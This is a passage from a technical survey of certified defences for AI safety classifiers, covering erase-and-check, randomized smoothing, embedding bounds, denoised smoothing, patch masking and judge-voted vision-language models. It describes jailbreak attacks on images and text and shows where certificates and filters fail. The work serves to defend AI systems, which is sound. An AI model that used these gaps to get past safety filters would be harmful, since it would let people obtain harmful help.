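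The proof by Kumar and colleagues requires one of the shortened versions to be the whole original request, but no deletion can turn "chicken" back into "kitchen". Erasing "chicken" leaves eleven words, "Tell me how to build a bomb with things from the", and the certificate is not based on any check of the base classifier on those words. Increasing the erase limit from one word to three raises the number of versions in the infusion form from 13 to 299, but the original is still not among them.

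A good base classifier would probably flag the eleven words anyway, though this is less certain because Kumar and colleagues deliberately made theirs lenient towards fragments.

An operator could repair the proof by testing fragments of the original request in advance. Suppose an altered transcript has s replaced words, i added words and e missing words. Erasing the s + i new words leaves the original request without s + e of its words. So if the base classifier flags the original no matter which s + e words are missing, the infusion form with an erase limit of at least s + i will flag the altered transcript.

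For one replaced word, the operator has to test twelve fragments. Eleven keep the word "bomb", but the twelfth reads "Tell me how to build a with things from the kitchen", and a good classifier should let it pass. The repaired certificate therefore fails for this request. It should fail, because one replacement could also turn "bomb" into "birdhouse", and a bound that only counts words doesn't distinguish that change of meaning from a harmless mishearing.

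### Text certificates that suit a converter

The guarantee from smoothing with masks or random replacements covers replaced words. But speech recognizers also drop, split and merge words, which shifts the words that follow, and a position-by-position comparison works poorly when words shift.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, handles this better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so a dropped word counts as one edit wherever it stood. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits by deleting tokens at random and counting the classifier's votes on the shortened inputs, with an adjustable decision threshold. *AdaptDel* also uses random deletion. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the *RS-Del* method from two classes to many, though a classifier that only labels inputs safe or unsafe does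 not need this.

| Text certificate | One word added | One word replaced | One word dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, infusion form | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Masking or uniform replacement | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Random deletion | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Covered" here means a large enough certificate of this type would include the change, but the vote may still be too close to certify even one edit.

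*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gets an edit-distance certificate without random sampling. Its method, LipsLev, needs a known limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the text changes. With that limit, one run of the classifier gives a radius that holds with certainty and applies to the classifier itself instead of a smoothed version. This requirement is demanding enough to rule out simply wrapping the method around an existing language model.

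### Bounding how far a transcript can move

An edit-distance certificate is useful only if the operator also knows how many edits an attacker can cause by changing the sound. Kumar and Goldstein designed center smoothing for problems of this kind, where a function's output is a set, an image or a text instead of a label. (Kumar also led the later work on erase-and-check.) The procedure needs a way to measure the distance between two outputs, and for one input it runs as follows:

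1. Make n noisy copies of the input and run the function on each.
2. Choose as the smoothed output the result with the smallest median distance to all the results.
3. Check on new noisy copies that about half of the results lie close enough to this centre, and abstain if they do not.
4. To certify an input budget b, run the function on m more copies and find a radius R around the centre that contains at least a share p of the results, plus a small allowance for sampling error.
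5. Report that no input change of size b or less can move the smoothed output by more than 3R.

The share p comes from the Gaussian bound on vote shares, used in reverse:

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + b/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is a safety margin, usually 0.05 in the experiments. If a share p of the results for the original input falls within R of their centre, more than half of the results for any altered input within the budget also fall within R of that centre.

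The rest of the argument is geometric. It ignores sampling error and first assumes that the procedure can find the exact centre of the smallest ball containing half the results. For the altered input, this ball has a radius of at most R, because the ball of radius R around the old centre already contains more than half the results. The two balls must share a point, since one contains at least half the results and the other contains more than half. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre can be computationally infeasible, so the procedure uses one of the sampled results instead. The ball around that result may need twice the radius, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R.

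Kumar and Goldstein's proofs require only that the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Edit distance is symmetric because undoing the edits that turn text A into text B takes the same number of steps. It obeys the triangle inequality because editing A into B and then B into C is one way to edit A into C. So center smoothing applies to transcripts in principle. Word error rate, the usual score in speech recognition, is less suitable because it divides the edit distance by the length of the reference text, so swapping the two texts can change the result.

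The published experiments used other outputs. Kumar and Goldstein ran a face detector on photographs of celebrities and certified how far an attacker could shift the box it drew around a face. At input budgets up to 0.5, with noise half that size, the median guarantee was that the new box would overlap the old one by at least 80 percent. Across their experiments, certifying an input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

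A face box can shift a little and remain useful, but transcripts change by whole words, and text certificates cover only a few changed words. For a budget of 2σ, the required share p is about 98.3 percent, and the sampling allowance with a million noisy copies raises it to about 98.5 percent. If that share of the transcripts lies within one edit of the centre, the guarantee limits an attacker to three edits.

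If the text certificate has a radius of two edits, roughly the number of replaced tokens that Chen and colleagues could certify on short prompts, the chain works only if R is zero. That means 98.5 percent of the noisy copies must give the same transcript word for word. If the centre were exact, the factor would be two instead of three, and R = 1 would be just enough. Speech recognizers seem far from meeting either condition, since Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 noisy copies.

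Reducing the budget to σ lowers p to about 0.87, so up to an eighth of the noisy transcripts could be far from the centre without affecting R. But ordinary variation is still multiplied by three, so a single edit of variation counts as three edits, which is more than a two-edit certificate covers.

### Voting on verdicts instead of transcripts

Olivier and Raj prove a related result for speech. Suppose more than half of the noisy transcripts, a share p, have a word error rate below k relative to some sentence s. Then more than half still do after adding any sound with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the Gaussian certificate with "the transcript is close to s" in place of an "unsafe" vote. They warn that such guarantees are very hard to compute in practice, because a useful level of confidence takes thousands of runs of a large speech recognizer.

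To certify a safety classifier on audio, the operator can add Gaussian noise to copies of the recording, transcribe each copy, classify each transcript, and count the "unsafe" verdicts. The speech recognizer and the text classifier together act as one base classifier that takes sound as input, so the ordinary Gaussian certificate applies to the pair. The transcripts can differ widely without weakening the certificate, as long as the text classifier flags all of them.

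This direct vote certifies a radius at least as large as the route through Olivier and Raj's result does, and it doesn't use the text certificate. Suppose a share p of the noisy transcripts lies close to s, and a text certificate guarantees an "unsafe" verdict on every text that close. Then at least a share p of the verdicts is "unsafe", since the classifier may also flag transcripts further away.

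The text certificate becomes useful again when the protected model must receive the same text that the classifier checked. Voting on verdicts produces a label but no single agreed transcript. Center smoothing produces a transcript that the operator can pass to both the classifier and the protected model, but the operator then has to meet the much stricter requirement that the words themselves be stable.

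### Certifying embeddings instead of text

Many multimodal classifiers label an image or recording without first converting it to text. An encoder turns the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a final stage labels the embedding. If the final stage assigns the same label to every embedding within a distance r of the original, a guarantee for the image or recording requires only a limit on how much the embedding can change when the input changes by a given amount.

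An encoder E has Lipschitz constant L if

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. An input change smaller than r/L then moves the embedding by less than r, so the verdict has a certified radius of r/L in the input. With r = 0.5 and L = 100, the certified radius is 0.005.

Some encoders place pictures and their captions in the same embedding space, which suggests a way to carry a guarantee from text to images. Suppose an operator has certified an "unsafe" verdict for every embedding within r of a harmful caption's embedding, and a harmful picture's embedding lies at distance a from the caption's. If a is less than r, the picture has a margin of r − a and a certified input radius of (r − a)/L. This requires a text certificate stated as a distance between embeddings, but the certificates for erased, masked and replaced tokens are stated as a number of tokens. Attackers can also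 exploit the shared space. Jain and colleagues describe inputs that look harmless but whose embeddings line up with an unrelated concept from another channel.

The larger obstacle is L. The simplest way to bound it is to multiply the layers' constants, but the product grows quickly. If each of 24 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 16,800, and an embedding radius of 0.5 shrinks to an input radius of about 0.00003. The true constant may be much smaller, but the certificate has to use a proven upper bound.

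Some common architectures have no finite Lipschitz constant in general. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, point out that the standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, is provably not Lipschitz continuous. They also list vision transformers among the networks that are Lipschitz continuous. Both statements can be true because the failure arises for inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Even a finite constant may be far too large to give a useful guarantee.

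### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues replace the worst case with an average. For pairs of data points, they divide the difference in the model's loss, a measure of its error, by the distance between the two points in one of the network's hidden layers. A model is ε-knowledge continuous if the average of this ratio over the data is below ε. Because the distance is measured inside the network, the definition applies equally to text, images and sound, and doesn't require a separate measure of distance between sentences.

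In its simplest form, their theorem concerns data points within a distance δ of a chosen reference set, as the hidden layer represents them. The probability that such a point's loss differs from the reference by more than η, on average, is at most

εδ/η.

With ε = 0.02, δ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the bound is 2 percent.

This guarantee is much weaker for security than it sounds, because the 2 percent is a share of ordinary data, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random from ordinary data. Someone who can find the bad 2 percent will use only those inputs. The error level in randomized smoothing is different because it concerns random noise that the defender draws and the attacker cannot choose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect against attacks from outside the data distribution, and name attacks on large language models as an example.

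They also caution that a certified region in a hidden layer may not be directly informative about inputs. For text, much of the hidden layer's space is "dead", meaning that no actual sentence maps to it. To turn a hidden-layer distance into a set of permitted inputs, an operator would need a map from embeddings back to inputs. For images, Sun and colleagues can derive an input-space bound, but its probability of failure includes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so large constants are again a problem.

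Knowledge continuity looks more useful as a training aid. Sun and colleagues added a penalty for large ratios when they trained three language models to judge whether film reviews were positive. Under an automated attack called TextFooler, BERT's accuracy rose from 47.9 to 75.1 percent and GPT-2's from 63.9 to 87.8 percent. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same or improved slightly. These results cover only one known attack, and a stronger one could lower the accuracy.

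### Smoothing the encoder

Randomized smoothing can supply the encoder bound that multiplying layer constants can't. The operator scales each embedding to length 1 and replaces the encoder's output with its average over many noisy copies of the input. A bound that Kumar and Goldstein quote as a baseline then implies that an input change of size b moves the average embedding by at most

2 · (2Φ(b/2σ) − 1),

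which is never more than about 0.8b/σ. So the smoothed encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8/σ, however large or erratic the original network is. With σ = 0.25, that is 3.2, and an embedding radius of 0.5 becomes an input radius of about 0.16.

This bound is the same for every input, so it ignores how steady the encoder is on a particular picture. Xia and colleagues make use of that information. They measure the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the original image and the embeddings of its noisy copies. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They rescale the average to a score S between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. Their theorem guarantees that after any attack of size b, the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding and the original clean embedding is at least

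2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − b/σ) − 1,

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than b/σ.

The formula resembles the Gaussian certificate for vote shares because both rest on the same argument. S is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so shifting the noise can lower it no further than it could lower a vote share of the same value. The average of embeddings of length 1 has length at most 1, so when the average similarity is positive, the similarity of the averaged embedding is at least as high.

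Xia and colleagues state a certified radius for keeping the similarity above 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees and allows a large change in meaning. Suppose a safety classifier flags every embedding within 60 degrees of an "unsafe" direction, and a harmful picture lies 40 degrees from that direction. The picture is certain to stay flagged only if an attack turns its embedding by at most 20 degrees, so the similarity has to stay above about 0.94. If noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.98 to the original, S is 0.99 and the certified radius is about 0.45σ. With the threshold of 0.5 the radius would be 1.65σ, but an attacker could move the picture out of the "unsafe" region well before reaching it.

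Ordinary encoders score poorly on S because their training did not include noisy images. Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so Xia and colleagues leave it unchanged and add two small trained components, a denoiser in front of it and a module behind it that corrects the embedding. They applied this to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, and report certified bounds large enough to be meaningful. The theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, so an operator who estimates it from a finite sample also has to allow for sampling error.

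The method could also reduce the mismatch between the classifier and the protected model, because both can use the same smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues put their smoothed encoders into existing multimodal models without retraining the models, which then performed much better under attack. The proof covers the embedding and any final stage that compares cosine similarities, such as a classifier or an image search. It does not cover a decoder that generates an answer, because a small change in the embedding's direction may still change the words.

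None of these studies produced a certified safety classifier. Kumar and Goldstein certified boxes and images, Olivier and Raj left practical certification of transcripts to future work, and Xia and colleagues derived their prediction certificates for general classification and for matching images with text. Anyone combining these methods with a safety classifier would first have to measure R or S on harmful recordings and images, because a score on ordinary photographs gives no assurance about harmful inputs.

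## Certifying decisions on images

Gaussian smoothing needs a base classifier that still classifies images correctly under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, which is affordable for a modestly sized network. A safety classifier built on a large pretrained model has been trained mostly on clean images, and few operators can afford to retrain such a model.

### Denoising before classifying

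*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. The smoothing proof applies to the pair as a single base classifier, so the certificate is valid no matter what the denoiser does to the picture. A poor denoiser reduces the winning class's share of the votes, which shrinks the certified radius.

This first version used specially trained denoisers and certified 33 percent of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the figure to 71 percent with a ready-made diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A generator starts from pure noise and applies the diffusion model hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues apply it once to each noisy copy:

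1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion model's training that had the same ratio of noise to picture. At each stage the model saw √c times a picture plus √(1 − c) times standard Gaussian noise, so the right stage is the one where (1 − c)/c = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy copy by √c, which puts it on the scale the model expects, and run the model once to estimate the clean picture.
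4. Classify the estimate and count the vote.

More passes give a sharper picture, but each extra pass adds fresh noise that destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gap with plausible details that may belong to a different object. A single pass leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful, and the classifiers did better on it. The one exception was on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, where a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 36 to 54 percent. This method ran the diffusion model 35 times for each copy.

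Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet pictures using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last column of this table adds the largest radius provable with 10,000 copies at an error level of 0.001, about 3.2σ.

| Noise σ | Correct without attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |
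| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 3.2 |

The zeros reflect the number of copies and don't measure the classifier's accuracy. At σ = 0.5, even if the classifier labeled all 10,000 copies of a picture correctly, the picture would have no certificate at a radius of 2.0.

Denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 0.5, the 71 percent in the first row is far above the 49 percent that Cohen and colleagues certified with their noise-trained classifier. At a radius of 3.0, the two methods are almost level, and two other methods that use specially trained classifiers certified more than 20 percent. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise, the diffusion model generates an object from the wrong category.

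Later work has mostly tried to make the classifier robust to the denoiser's mistakes. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, found that the classifier's confidence is a good indicator of which denoised pictures contain invented content, and they used it to select pictures for further training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, started from the fact that the denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's noise estimate, so the same error distorts the picture more when σ is large. They searched for the noise that led to the worst misclassifications and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

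On ImageNet, their classifier certified 74 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 64 percent at 1.0 and 56 percent at 1.5. Training the same classifier on ordinary denoised pictures gave 68, 59 and 49 percent, and using it without further training gave 62, 54 and 40 percent. The exact margins are uncertain because the test set had only 100 pictures, so each one accounts for a percentage point. But the gain appears at every radius they tested, and they found similar gains on two other datasets.

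*Beyond Classification* (2025) puts a general-purpose vision model with a small task-specific head after the denoiser, which is probably how an operator would build an image safety classifier. If the denoiser replaces a small harmful detail with invented content, the harmful picture gets fewer "unsafe" votes and its certified radius shrinks. If it invents a weapon in a noisy copy of a harmless picture, that copy adds an "unsafe" vote, and at a very low decision threshold a few such votes are enough for a false alarm.

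Computing time is another obstacle. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on one graphics card with batches of 32. Certifying one picture takes about four hours if that figure applies to each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to a whole batch.

### New prompts for the same picture

CLIP can classify pictures into categories that nobody trained it on. A user describes each category in a short prompt, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP picks the prompt whose embedding has the largest dot product with the picture's embedding. An operator could extend the classifier to a new kind of forbidden content by describing it in a prompt. But each change of prompt creates a new classifier, and certificates for the old one don't apply to it.

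Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, addressed a similar problem, the small changes that engineers make when they compress a network. Suppose the old classifier gives the leading label at least a share p of the votes, and the new classifier disagrees with it on at most a share ζ of noisy copies. In the worst case every disagreement costs the leading label a vote, so the new classifier has a certified radius of at least

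σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With p = 0.99 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 2.33σ to 2.05σ. The method saves time because estimating a small ζ takes fewer copies, typically 10,000 instead of 100,000.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to CLIP in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. Contrary to their expectation, even prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98 could produce very different votes. So for each picture, they searched 70 known prompts for the one whose votes best matched the new prompt's. At σ = 0.25, about 30 percent of pictures had a known prompt whose votes differed from the new prompt's on less than 1 percent of the copies. The rest needed a full certification, and the average speedup for one version of CLIP was only 1.32 times. At σ = 1.0, the method was slightly slower than certifying from scratch.

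The confidence level stated for the procedure, as printed, is also too high. The procedure chooses the closest of 70 prompts and then bounds the disagreement using the same 10,000 copies, so it favours prompts that matched by luck. Dividing the allowed error by 70 would fix this and loosen the bound only slightly. If the two prompts agreed on all 10,000 copies, the bound on ζ at an error level of 0.001 would rise from about 0.0007 to 0.0011.

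Reusing stored embeddings was much simpler and worked better. CLIP computes a picture's embedding independently of the prompt, so Nirala and colleagues stored the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies and compared them with each new prompt. This gives exactly the same certificate as the full procedure and cut the time per picture from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, but it requires hundreds of megabytes of storage for each picture and noise level.

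To save space, they also tried replacing the stored embeddings with random draws from a fitted normal distribution. This version sometimes produced a radius larger than the standard procedure could certify. Reducing the estimated vote share by 1 percent prevented this in their tests, but there is no proof that it always will, so the result is an estimate rather than a certificate.

For a safety classifier, stored embeddings save time when an operator checks one picture against many prompts, such as separate descriptions of weapons, nudity and self-harm. The first prompt on a new picture still takes the full 67 seconds.

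The radii from these experiments also need converting before they can be compared with others. Nirala and colleagues measured them after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides each colour value by roughly 0.27, so a radius of 0.5 on their scale is only about 0.13 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They warn that CLIP's robustness in ordinary pixel values is quite limited. Carlini and colleagues made a smaller correction, halving their radii because their diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1.

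A more recent paper on models of this type, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026), certifies predictions against other kinds of change. It uses text prompts to define gradual changes in shape, size or style.

### Voting on the protected model's answers

Seferis and colleagues apply smoothing to the protected model itself. They add noise only to the picture and keep the user's prompt fixed. A vision-language model answers in sentences, and two noisy copies of one picture rarely lead to the same sentence, so counting identical answers would be useless. The second language model, the judge, therefore labels each answer harmful or harmless, and these labels are counted as the votes.

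The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 as the protected model and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters as the judge. The noise had σ = 0.5 and the error level was 0.001. The test cases came from an attack that pairs one of 40 harmful requests, such as a request for a plan to rob a bank, with an unrelated harmless picture. The model usually refuses when the picture is unaltered, so the attacker adds noise to the picture until the model complies.

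The certificate guarantees that the majority stays "harmless" for every change to the picture within the radius. With 10,000 copies, Seferis and colleagues found average radii similar to those of ordinary image classifiers. One of the four requests they show individually got no certificate because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers to it.

They acknowledge that the smoothed system returns a label, while the original model returns text. This matters a great deal if the operator uses the majority vote as a filter and then shows the user the model's answer to the picture as received, without added noise. The certificate guarantees that an attack within the radius won't change a "harmless" verdict, so the filter will still let the request through. But the certificate doesn't cover the answer the user sees, which may well be harmful even if most of the picture's noisy copies lead to refusals.

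The operator has to send the user one of the answers that the judge accepted. Another version of the method by Seferis and colleagues similarly groups answers with the same meaning and returns a representative of the largest group. They also describe a version for robots, where each possible action, such as opening the gripper, is its own class.

The guarantee covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't hold if an attacker also rewords the request. Delattre and colleagues deal with simultaneous changes to the image and the request.

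In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) instead vary the prompt and keep the picture fixed. Their defence paraphrases the question, splits it into simpler questions and combines the answers. It improved accuracy under several attacks but has no certificate. Every query contains the same attacked picture, so no theorem limits how many of the answers the attacker can change.

### How many copies are enough

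Generating 10,000 answers to one request is too slow for most uses, and Seferis and colleagues derived a rule for how much a smaller sample costs. On average, n copies give a radius equal to this share of what infinitely many would give:

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

Here z depends on the error level and is about 3.29 when that level is 0.001. The following table shows the rule alongside their timings on four A100 graphics cards and the largest radius provable from n unanimous votes at σ = 0.5.

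| Copies | Predicted share of the ideal radius | Largest provable radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 0.57 | about 1.6 s |
| 100 | 46% | 0.75 | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.23 | about 38 s |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1.60 | over 6 min, if time grows in proportion |

The measurements agree well with the rule. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60 percent of the average with 1,000 copies and about half of the average with 10,000. Certified accuracy, averaged over different radii, was around 10 percent lower than with 1,000 copies and 15 percent lower than with 10,000. The rule also held at two other noise levels, with more closely matched pictures, and with Llama 3.2 as the protected model.

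The constant 1.64 is a compromise. The calculated value is about 2.5 at a vote share of 0.7, 1.3 at 0.95 and 2.8 at 0.999, but the derivation treats one term as almost constant for vote shares above 0.7. A model that refuses almost every time therefore loses more from a small sample than the rule predicts, since 100 votes are too few to establish a share of 0.999. For the same reason, certified accuracy with 100 copies is zero at any radius above 0.75, even when the average loss looks small.

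Processing up to about 50 copies took hardly longer than processing one, because the graphics cards ran them in parallel. Seferis and colleagues caution that this may not hold for a public service, where the operator already fills each batch with requests from other users.

### When the judge is wrong

The certificate covers the judge's verdicts whether or not the judge is any good. The judge's accuracy matters once an operator wants to conclude that the answers really are harmless. Let q be the proven share of answers that the judge labels harmless, and p the share that truly are. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge errs with the same probability e on harmful and harmless answers. Then q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and solving for p gives

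p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, the corrected share p is 0.944. The correction raises the share because a judge with balanced errors takes more votes from the majority than it adds. They therefore conclude that an operator who knows only that e is below 0.5 can safely use q.

That conclusion fails if the errors are one-sided. Suppose the judge mistakes 5 percent of harmful answers for harmless ones and never makes the opposite error. Then p = (0.90 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.895, which is below q. At σ = 0.5, the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63, but a worse judge can reverse the result. If it misses 30 percent of harmful answers and q is 0.60, only 43 percent of the answers are harmless, so the operator certifies a harmless majority when most answers are harmful.

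The judge's errors are quite likely to be one-sided, because its instructions include the model's answer but not the user's request. An answer such as "Mix them in equal parts and seal the container" looks harmless without the question.

If a is the probability that the judge misses a harmful answer and b the probability that it flags a harmless one, the general formula is

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

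So q is a safe bound only when a/(a + b) is at most q. At q = 0.90, this condition holds if the judge misses harmful answers at no more than nine times the rate at which it flags harmless ones. An operator who has an upper limit for a but knows nothing about b should use (q − a)/(1 − a), the lowest value the formula allows.

A guarantee has to hold for the answers to the particular picture and prompt being certified. Noisy copies of one picture tend to produce similar answers, so a judge that misses 5 percent of harmful answers overall may miss nearly all of them for one request.

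### How small the radii are

Many attacks on images use an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, which a person can barely see. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that allows an ℓ2 length of

(8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

The largest radius that can be proved with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about one brightness level, which is an eighth of the attacker's budget.

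More copies won't close the gap, because at σ = 0.5 a radius of 12.2 would require a unanimous vote of roughly 10¹³¹ copies. With 10,000 copies, the same radius would require noise of σ = 3.8, almost four times the whole range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

Lowering the decision threshold to the one Delattre and colleagues use increases the largest provable radius somewhat. The radius then corresponds to 2.3 brightness levels per value at σ = 0.5 and 4.7 at σ = 1.0, provided every noisy copy of the harmful picture still gets an "unsafe" vote.

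Switching to a different distance doesn't help much either. Nirala and colleagues point out that smoothing certificates for distances other than ℓ2 shrink with the square root of the number of values in the input. For this image, that means dividing the radius of 1.6 by 388, which leaves one brightness level.

An operator who reads "certified at radius 1.0" as protection against the usual invisible noise would be wrong by a factor of about 12.

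### Certificates against patches

Some attackers change a small area of an image as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on an object before someone photographs it. A square patch over 2 percent of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. Turning it from black to white changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 55, far outside any radius in the experiments above. But the rest of the image stays the same, and a defender can exploit this by covering the patch.

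PatchCleanser, a widely used defence of this kind, starts from a maximum patch size. The operator chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it sits. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the choice as a tradeoff, since larger patches need larger masks and more masks mean more checks. For the 32-pixel patch, 36 overlapping masks in a 6 by 6 grid are enough if each is 64 pixels wide, which hides about 8 percent of the image per mask.

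The defence classifies the picture under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they differ, it keeps each mask that gave a minority label in place and adds a second mask from the set, trying every one in turn. If all of these doubly masked pictures get the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes the test, it returns the majority label.

An image is certified if the base classifier labels the original correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let m be a mask that covers it. With m in place, the attacked image is identical to the masked original, so it gets the correct label. Any mask that yields a wrong label will fail the second round, because adding m hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, m passes the second round and the defence returns the correct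 label.

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds with certainty and needs no random sampling. With 36 masks, certifying an image takes 666 checks, one for each single mask and each pair. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1 percent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 percent of the pixels.

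*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masking instead of PatchCleanser's two, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. It reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. *PatchDEMUX* extends patch certificates to classifiers that give an image several labels at once, which would suit a safety classifier with separate categories such as violence and nudity.

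The results depend heavily on where the important content is in the image. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tried PatchCleanser on traffic signs with normally trained classifiers and could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 percent of the pictures. Many signs differ only in a small central symbol, which one mask can hide. They instead trained the classifier on pictures with pairs of masks applied, most often near the centre. Under actual patch attacks, this raised the accuracy of one defended network from 74.6 to 85.7 percent.

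The 74.6 percent is far higher than the certified figures. Normally trained classifiers resisted most of the patches that Saxena and Verma tried, yet almost none of the classifiers' decisions had a proof of robustness. The share of decisions that would withstand the best possible attack lies somewhere between the two rates.

### Erase-and-check on image regions

PatchCleanser protects every label equally, but a safety classifier mainly has to protect the "unsafe" label. That allows a simpler rule, modelled on erase-and-check for text. The operator classifies the full picture and each masked version, and labels the picture unsafe if any of them is classified as unsafe. This takes 37 checks in the example above.

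A harmful picture x is certified if the base classifier flags it under each mask in the set. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, some mask covers it, and the pixels left visible are the same as those in x under that mask. The base classifier flags those pixels, so the rule flags the attacked picture. PatchCleanser requires the right label under every pair of masks, which includes each mask alone, so this rule also certifies any harmful picture that PatchCleanser can certify.

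The condition is stricter than its counterpart for text because masking a patch doesn't restore the pixels underneath, whereas deleting an added suffix restores the original prompt. Certified accuracy on images is therefore the share of harmful images that the base classifier flags under all 36 masks, and the operator has to measure it with the masks in place.

A strip added along one edge of an intact picture is an exception, like sound added to the end of a recording, because one of the possible crops restores the original exactly.

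An image will usually get no certificate if a single mask can cover all of its harmful content. Sometimes it shouldn't get one, because a patch over that content would make the image harmless, as when the only hateful thing in a photograph is a small emblem on a jacket. But a patch could also alter the emblem just enough to confuse the classifier while people still recognize it, and the rule gives no guarantee against that.

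*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticizes PatchCleanser because the defender has to know the patch size in advance. The simpler rule has the same weakness, since the defender must guess the patch size to choose a mask size. Bigger masks cover bigger patches but hide more of the harmful content. Covering two separate patches requires pairs of masks, which brings the number of checks back into the hundreds. The rule offers no guarantee against faint noise over the whole picture.

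Resizing can also invalidate the proof. If software shrinks the picture before classifying it, the patch's colours blend into neighbouring pixels, so a mask that exactly fitted the patch no longer removes all of its influence. The operator should either apply the masks before the picture is shrunk or make them slightly larger.

False alarms are the practical limit, as they are for text, and masking can cause them. A grey square over a swimsuit may make an ordinary beach photograph look like censored nudity. Training the classifier on masked harmless images should help, much as Kumar and colleagues trained their text classifier on fragments of harmless prompts.

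Like the other certificates for the "unsafe" label, this one doesn't cover attacks that start from a harmless picture, such as taking a photograph of a kitten and adding a patch designed to make the protected model obey a harmful request.

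## Certifying decisions on sound and speech

A digital recording is a list of numbers, so the Gaussian proof applies to sound as it does to images. An image classifier normally takes pixel values, but an audio classifier may take any of several lists derived from the same recording. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, point out that a smoothing certificate covers only changes to the list that receives the noise. They compare adding noise to the waveform, to spectral features, and to a waveform that the software then clips or rescales. All three methods give valid certificates, but the certificates cover different kinds of changes.

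### Where to add the noise

The waveform is the raw sequence of air pressure measurements. If the operator adds noise to these measurements, the certificate covers every change to the waveform with an ℓ2 norm up to R. This guarantee fits attacks that mix faint noise into a recording.

Many classifiers first convert the waveform into log-mel features. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy of each frame in a few dozen frequency bands, and takes the logarithm of each measurement. Park and colleagues use 64 bands and start a new 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds. If the operator adds noise to these features, the certificate covers changes to the features.

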